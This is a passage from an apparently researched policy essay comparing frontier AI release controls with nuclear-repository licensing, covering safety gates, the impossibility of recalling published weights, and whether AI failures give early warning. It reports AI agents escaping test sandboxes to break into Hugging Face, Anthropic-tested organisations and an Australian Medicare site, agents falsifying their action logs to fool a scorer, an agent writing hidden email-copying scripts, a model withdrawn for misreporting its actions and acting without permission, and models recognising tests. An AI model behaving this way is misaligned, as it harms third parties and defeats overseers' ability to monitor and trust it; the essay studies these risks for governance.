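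Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Even so, the assessors will see far more of OpenAI's evidence than the Japanese regulator saw of the plant operator's at Hamaoka.

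### Gates before release

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, the first model to be classified there, because it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

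| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level for hacking |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | It places Astra at the Critical level and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
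| September | It begins a restricted release |
| 18 November | It announces that models need a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to outside use |

OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The version for ordinary users has more safeguards, which OpenAI warned could interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This staged release resembles the pilot phase at Cigéo.

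OpenAI's announcement of 1 September does not include a pass mark for Astra. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, the model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards should catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. But without knowing what refusal rate would have been too low, an outsider can't tell how close Astra came to failing, or whether it could have failed.

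OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews whose decisions an internal advisory group may examine and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee. These reviews are not hold points in the strict sense, because no regulator decides whether a model may advance. The board committee is more independent than a project manager, but it has no legal duty to refuse a model that falls short of a public standard.

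### Who can stop a model

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI rejected a finished product, whereas no authority in Finland or Sweden has yet rejected a finished repository.

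But this refusal cost much less, because OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base and so kept most of its investment. Altman described the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users. It is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that is both unsafe and annoying to use, but a model that customers love and that fails only on safety would be a harder test.

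OpenAI's guidelines let the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run, but all of them work for the company that would bear the cost of a stop. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI had left former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the safety-case programme. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal, but a veto or a dissent report offers little protection if the people responsible for it fear for their jobs.

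In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may only let a less careful one move ahead. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

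In November Anthropic nevertheless postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A company can evidently pause without a binding promise to do so, and can decide for itself when it is satisfied.

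As long as a developer controls every copy of a model, it can reverse a deployment by cutting off access or returning to an earlier saved version.

### What the law adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer. These powers are quite close to the NRC's power to issue orders, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

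| Measure | What it is | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties to assess and report, with a power to intervene | No public order to withdraw a model appears to exist |
| California's frontier AI law | A duty to publish and report | OpenAI has written a framework to comply with it |
| New York's RAISE Act | A duty to publish and report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
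| Illinois SB 315 | A duty to undergo annual audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | A voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors | OpenAI cites it as the basis for its four assessors |

None of these is a licence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the European and the Californian rules. Under the European rules, OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Reviews under this reporting duty are far more frequent than any nuclear review in this comparison, but OpenAI can keep offering a model while it reassesses it.

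In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Such an order would work much like a licence for one company. Courts can act without waiting for Congress, but a judge would have to decide a technical question without the specialist staff that STUK had for Onkalo.

### Proposals for a licence

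*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the idea, proposing safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models and considering licensing as one way to enforce the standards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. By late 2026, the leading companies were also asking for some of these measures.

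In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible American law. His proposals include risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators embedded in companies, and independent tests with government power to block an unsafe model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

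Under a proposal by Anthropic's head, state agencies or licensed private testers would test models, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If a developer had to pass the tests before release, the system would amount to a licence, even if Congress did not call it one. OpenAI published its own plan the same day, which would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

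Congress has passed neither plan. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Some lawmakers think licensing is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

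There are four main objections to licensing:

Regulatory capture is a risk because the companies that know most about the models will help to write the rules. In October, safety advocates complained that a leaked bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body in early 2027. The risk would be smaller if the government did the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

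**Barriers to entry.** OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For a small company, this cost would be proportional to its size, but fixed costs are harder on newcomers. Apollo's assessment will take about two person-years, which is trivial for OpenAI but would be a heavy burden on a company with ten employees. A licence that applied only above a high capability threshold would spare most small companies, if regulators could measure capability.

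**Weak measurement.** OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values. Weak measurement is the most serious of the four objections, because even a regulator with full legal power could not tell which models to stop.

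President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei proposes instead to block chip exports to China, which would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. This could work while the lead lasts. Repositories don't face this competitive pressure, since a delay at Onkalo gives no other country a reason to bury its fuel faster.

A developer building a safety case may start looking for reasons to believe its system is safe, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. The dissent report partly remedies this. A safety case also applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A repository has one context, but people can use the same general-purpose model for medical advice and for running a company's servers.

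### Review intervals and the speed of change

METR, a research organisation and one of OpenAI's four assessors, measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this length at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at about three months since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much task length would grow between reviews at each rate.

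| Interval | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (the longest wait Amodei proposes) | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months (OpenAI's reassessment under EU rules) | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year (Illinois audits) | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 years (WIPP's original cycle) | 1 million times | 33,000 times | 380 times |

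A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in a year (three doublings) and 32,768 in five years (15 doublings).

These figures extend a trend and are not a forecast. Over five years, the fastest and slowest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of more than 2,700, and a shortage of chips, electricity or money could lower all of these rates. The measure would also stop making sense, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and 33,000 times 16 hours is about 260 years of full-time work, too long for any test. A model that can work eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

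The trend also describes the newest models, while the weights of a released model stay the same until its developer changes them. An annual audit could be frequent enough for an old model that does the same job in the same way, but it would be far too infrequent for the developer as a whole, which might release several new models between audits. The one-year row therefore shows the risk of approving a developer once a year and letting it release any model in between.

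A better system would reassess a model when something important changed. The regulator could list the triggers in the approval:

- the developer retrains the model, or a new model scores above the range in the safety case;
- the developer gives a model new tools, such as internet access or control of other software;
- someone finds a reliable way around a safeguard;
- monitoring finds more unauthorised actions than the developer predicted.

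Permission for the changed model or use would lapse until the regulator had accepted a revised safety case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a method for part of this process, borrowing from the self-driving car industry. Their system links individual claims in a safety case to measurable indicators, so that a bad reading shows which claims need revision. OpenAI has adopted parts of the idea. It commits to revise its model reports when further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk, and its training guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

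The weak point is the same as under Subpart F, where DOE decides whether a difference is "significant". A developer that wants to avoid a review can call a change minor, so the regulator should define the triggers in numbers where it can and check the logs. It should also set a fixed deadline for review even if no trigger is met, because some dangers grow even when the developer changes nothing. For example, criminals may get better at using an old model.

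Triggers could also produce more reviews than a regulator can handle. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI produced a new model every month and each review took three months, the regulator would always have three reviews open for OpenAI alone. The regulator could hire more staff or make the company wait, as STUK did with Posiva. But STUK took more than four and a half years to review one repository, and if task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 14,000-fold in that time.

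## Why a released AI model cannot be recalled

A developer can withdraw an AI model only while it controls every copy of the weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, give them to selected partners, or publish them for anyone to download.

| Where the weights are | Who can withdraw the model | What withdrawal achieves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer, by choice or under a government order | All use stops | Hours |
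| With selected partners | Each partner, under its contract or a government order | Use stops if every partner deletes its copies and none has leaked | Days or weeks, with no sure way to check |
| Published for download | Nobody | The developer stops offering new copies, but existing ones still work | Never complete |

A developer can require a partner by contract to delete the model's weights, and an auditor can search the partner's machines, but neither step can prove that no employee kept a copy. The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each of 20 partners has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

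### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models.

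According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone and announced this the same day. Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

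Anthropic used the interval to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It could apply the filter to every user at once because every request went through its servers. A developer can easily withdraw or repair a hosted model, though it cannot take back what users have already learned from it.

The order itself is harder to defend. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that regularly publishes its models' weights. Anthropic stands to benefit from this finding, but if it is right, the government switched off a model used by hundreds of millions of people over an ability that remained available in other models.

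### How fast copies spread

The French company Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. If everyone with a copy passed on another every 2.3 hours, one copy would become 1,024 in just under a day.

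Developers can also store each parameter in less than a byte. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Copying them over the same line would take about three and a half hours.

The retrieval period for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is 50 years, and retrieving buried waste becomes more expensive at each stage of the NEA's scale. Published model weights cannot be retrieved at all. Mistral could not have recalled its weights even if it had discovered a dangerous fault the morning after publishing them.

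Partial retrieval is also much less useful for a released model than for nuclear waste. An operator that retrieves 99 per cent of its canisters removes about 99 per cent of the hazard. Even if a developer could delete 99 per cent of the copies of its model, it would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more.

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. Most counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and miss copies that people pass on privately. Even *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the spread of open models, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public figures. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, was downloaded more than 400,000 times in a month, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025). Many of those downloads were probably partial or automated, but if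 only one in 1,000 produced a complete copy, that month added more than 400 copies.

A recall fails if even a few copies survive, so it makes little difference that models of this size are far from the most downloaded. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's own study, reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the site's top 25 by August, and that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date. Willison found that seven companies were already selling access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published it. Another Hugging Face user has posted a copy of the weight files along with the original description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

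A recall would also have to reach derivatives, new models people make by altering a published one. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models that users have altered to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

### How capability spreads without publication

A developer that never publishes its model's weights can still lose control of the model if someone steals the file. A thief can copy it as quickly as anyone else could, unless the developer limits how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying Mistral Large 4 would take almost ten days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Once the thief has the whole file, shutting down the original cuts off legitimate customers but not the thief.

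A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Some people suspect that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which scored close to the leading closed models on popular tests but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder. This is weak evidence, because tuning a model to the popular tests would produce a similar pattern. Withdrawing the original model would stop competitors from collecting more answers but would not affect a model they had already trained.

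Other developers can also reach the same capability independently. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If it had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

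Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

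If these lags hold, a regulator that withdraws a leading hosted model because of its hacking ability gains about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. That time is valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag may be shrinking and that AISI warns defenders have less time to prepare.

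### Controls that remain after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most likely chokepoints are the sites that host the files, the companies that sell access to the models, and the computers that run them.

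Hugging Face could delete a model's page, which would stop casual users and probably slow the model's spread. It seems to rarely delete models without safeguards, since altered models are available on the site. Even if it deleted a page, people who already had the file could post it elsewhere.

Licences mainly restrict companies that want to sell access to a model. Mistral requires these companies to obtain a separate commercial licence. Moonshot requires a separate agreement only if the company's group has revenue above 20 million dollars over 12 months. A developer could use similar terms to make large, law-abiding hosts drop a dangerous model. Criminals, who have no reason to respect a licence, and people running the model privately could still use it. The European Commission's legal power to recall a model is similarly limited, because the Commission can enforce it only against people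 it can find.

Computing power is a stronger barrier for the largest models. All the examples in Mistral's documentation run Large 4 on eight graphics processors, so many users would have to rent machines from a cloud provider, which could refuse to run the model. But a well-funded group could buy eight processors, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy may not know what they are running. The barrier also weakens with time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year.

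There is little evidence that any of these controls has stopped a determined user. They can probably reduce the number of people who use a dangerous model, which helps if the danger comes from careless or casual misuse. They offer much less protection if one capable attacker could cause the harm alone.

### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that open models increase transparency, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools.

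When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Developers could give approved defenders hosted access with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but a company under attack can't wait weeks for approval.

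Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and they make it easier for small companies to compete. One expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* thinks the leading American laboratories could lose ground if developers worldwide adopt Chinese models because they are easier to obtain.

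Some users benefit when a model cannot be recalled. A hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening because of an order that gave no specific reasons. No government or company could cut off a hospital running its own copy of Mistral Large 4. Such copies protect users from mistaken or political withdrawals, but they also keep running when a withdrawal is justified.

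Another argument is that regulators should count only the risk a new model adds to what is already available. Anthropic used similar reasoning about Fable 5, and it makes sense because banning a model that does nothing new would have drawbacks without making anyone safer. But small additions accumulate. If regulators allow each new model to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten successive releases can all pass while the danger grows to 2.6 times its original level.

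The result also depends on which models count as available. Suppose a company wants to publish weights that match a leading hosted model. The weights would add no capability beyond the hosted model's. But the hosted model's developer can still monitor it, repair it and switch it off, and the company could do none of these with its own model after publishing the weights. The fair comparison is therefore with weights that others have already published.

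### What has to come before publication

Publishing a model's weights is like permanently closing a nuclear waste repository, because the developer can no longer correct its mistakes. DOE would have to compare its predictions with monitoring data before closing Yucca Mountain. A developer should likewise have to compare its predictions with monitoring data from hosted use before publishing weights, because afterward it can't see most of what people do with the model. The developer can use a later review to warn defenders and improve the next model, but it can't undo the release.

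Tests before publication also need to be harsher than those for a hosted model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, but that figure is a poor guide to what the model will do once a user strips out the refusals. Testers should therefore measure what the model can do without them, and after further training by a skilled user.

Mistral's release was already partly staged, with 23 days between the preview and publication. But Mistral had promised at the start to publish by the end of the month, so the preview was not a hold point. It also improved the model in the meantime, so early users had tried a different version. A regulator could require a hosted period for the exact file the developer intends to publish, set pass marks before that period begins, and make publication depend on a separate decision.

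A three-month wait would increase open models' lag behind closed models from four months to seven, seriously harming open developers and the researchers and small companies that rely on them. The regulator could limit the harm by exempting models that are no more dangerous than those whose weights are already on the internet. The harder problem is that a hold point might apply only in Europe and the United States. Mistral itself reports that Chinese open models score higher than Large 4 on a general index of ability, so such a rule could delay a future Mistral model while a stronger Chinese one was already free to download.

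## Whether failures of advanced AI would appear early enough

A developer cannot recall published weights, and even a hosted model can do harm before anyone switches it off. Staged approval of AI therefore works only if a dangerous model gives a detectable sign before it does irreversible harm, with enough time left for people to act. As an inequality:

W > D + R

W is the time from the first detectable sign to irreversible harm, D is the time people take to notice the sign, and R is the time they take to respond. Better monitoring shortens D, and clear rules about who can stop a model shorten R. But W depends on how the model fails, and researchers disagree about whether it would be months or zero.

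### The argument that small failures come first

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Developers make models more capable, and give them more access, in fairly small steps.
2. A flaw that would cause a disaster in a very capable model causes smaller harm of the same kind in a weaker one.
3. People notice the smaller harm and work out what caused it.
4. They correct the cause before they take the next step.

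This is also the case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Some failures may appear only in real use. OpenAI looks for them by having AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then check whether something ChatGPT did wrong caused it. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called OpenAI's approach to safety "reckless experimenting on the public". The criticism has some merit, because the people who suffer the small failures have not agreed to be test subjects.

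The best-known account of gradual failure is *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He described AI systems that get steadily better at achieving what people can measure, such as profit, while society becomes less able to achieve what people actually want. There might be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also warned that if developers fix small failures efficiently, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make expensive changes.

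The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, because people can see a failure and tolerate it. When OpenAI's models misbehaved in a case involving a wiki, the company regarded it as another instance of a problem it had already documented, according to SiliconANGLE. The blogger thezvi, responding to an earlier disclosure by OpenAI, wrote that "we have become numb to all this" and that people now expect models to be misaligned.

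A company can have good financial reasons to tolerate a failure. If a model saves it 10 million dollars a year and causes 100,000 dollars of minor damage, the company will keep using it. But the damage may be evidence of a flaw that would do far more harm in a stronger model, and the company's accounts don't include that risk.

### The argument that the first serious failure could be the last

The pessimistic argument also has four premises:

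1. Training can give a capable model an aim that its developer did not intend.
2. The model can work out that people are watching it, and that they would retrain it or shut it down if it revealed this aim.
3. It therefore behaves well for as long as they could still stop it.
4. Eventually it becomes able to act despite them.

If all four hold, W is zero, because the first sign arrives together with the irreversible harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), add that developers can study a model only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that whatever they learn must then work the first time on a model strong enough to do so. A government that closes a repository is in a similar position.

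The best reply concerns the third premise. To stay hidden, a model would have to behave well in every copy through millions of tasks and judge correctly when it could win. Before producing such a model, developers would probably produce some that hide their unintended aims badly. A model that slipped only once in 100,000 tasks would still slip about ten times in a million.

The pessimists can answer that somebody has to notice those ten slips. Training the model not to repeat them may also make it better at hiding its slips, which could look the same as success from the outside.

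Much of the disagreement is about whether models will be able to conceal their aims reliably before they can do irreversible damage. There may be no warning signs if they can, though there should be some if the ability to do damage comes first.

### Three incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks, broke into computer systems without permission. The table gives the timing of three cases.

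| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Australian Medicare site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11 to 13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Developer noticed | 19 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Delay before noticing | 8 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest case | Up to 54 days |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| First containment | 20 July | 23 July | 15 September |

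The first case began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards and tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

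OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion had ended. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

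But there had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report says that around 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. A second alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI blocked the weakness it had found and restarted the tests two days later. Within a day, agents had found another way out.

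In this case W was long enough. People noticed a sign more than six weeks before the harm, and stopping the tests would have taken perhaps a day. The failure was in R, because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the signs meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. It already had a product monitoring system but had not connected it to the tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on some of the agents' records, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

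Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI had disclosed this one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

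Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Small failures may well come first, but developers have to search almost all their runs to see them.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around blocks on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure appears to count from the American date of the access, and in Australian time the gap was 83 days.

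The delay had several causes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. Staff took the site offline on 15 September, 88 days after the access. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and its investigation was to examine why.

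OpenAI takes longer to publish reports on cases that affect third parties than on other cases. This makes sense because publicity could attract attackers before the victim has repaired the fault, but that risk doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

### Weighing the incidents against the two arguments

These cases count as early signs. The agents did damage that people could repair, but pursuing a task by means the developer had not authorised would be far more dangerous in a stronger model. Other cases gave even earlier warning. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI could therefore investigate the behaviour before it harmed anyone.

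The incidents are also evidence that current models do not conceal their plans perfectly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted within days, without waiting until they were sure to win, and recorded their plans in written reasoning that investigators could read.

However, METR found that the agents studied ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check those records for cheating. About 7 per cent of the records METR assessed contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and did it clumsily, but their behaviour is uncomfortably close to what the second and third premises of the pessimistic argument describe.

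All of these incidents are consistent with the view that the worst failures will be abrupt, because the argument for that view concerns models that conceal their aims well and does not rule out weaker models that fail visibly. The incidents therefore favour the gradual view only weakly. If such incidents were 90 per cent likely when failures are generally gradual and 60 per cent likely when the worst ones are abrupt, someone who began with even odds should put the gradual view at 60 per cent. These percentages are invented, but an update of roughly this size seems right.

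Counts of known incidents also leave out failures that nobody detected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of them from May or June. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has tested the claim, and the two counts may use different definitions.

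Detection may be getting faster. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and it published the latest incident on Forlini's list, from 6 October, within ten days. But an October failure that takes three months to find would not appear on any list until January, so the most recent cases on a list are always ones that were found quickly.

The speed of the AI agents matters too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a method of cheating on every task in the hacking test. OpenAI's eight-day delay was tolerable because Hugging Face could cut off the intruders and replace its passwords. Even a one-day delay would have been too long if the attack had done permanent damage in an afternoon.

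Finding out how the behaviour developed would help answer this question. According to The Decoder, after the Hugging Face attack METR called for independent investigations into whether such behaviour emerges suddenly, which training runs reinforced it and whether the planned fixes address the cause. If investigators found that the behaviour had become slightly worse with each model in a series, that would be much better evidence for gradual failure than another list of incidents.

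### Models that recognise a test

D also depends on whether the available measurements still work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published experiments on covert actions, such as a model deliberately withholding information from its user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against such behaviour, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that recognising a test made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

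Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that the prompts testers write can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and propose supplementing them with real conversations. This should help testers find ordinary failures, but it helps less with failures that depend on a rare opportunity to do great harm, because few real conversations contain one.

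The likelihood ratio measures how much weaker the evidence from a test becomes when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and that a safe model always passes the tests.

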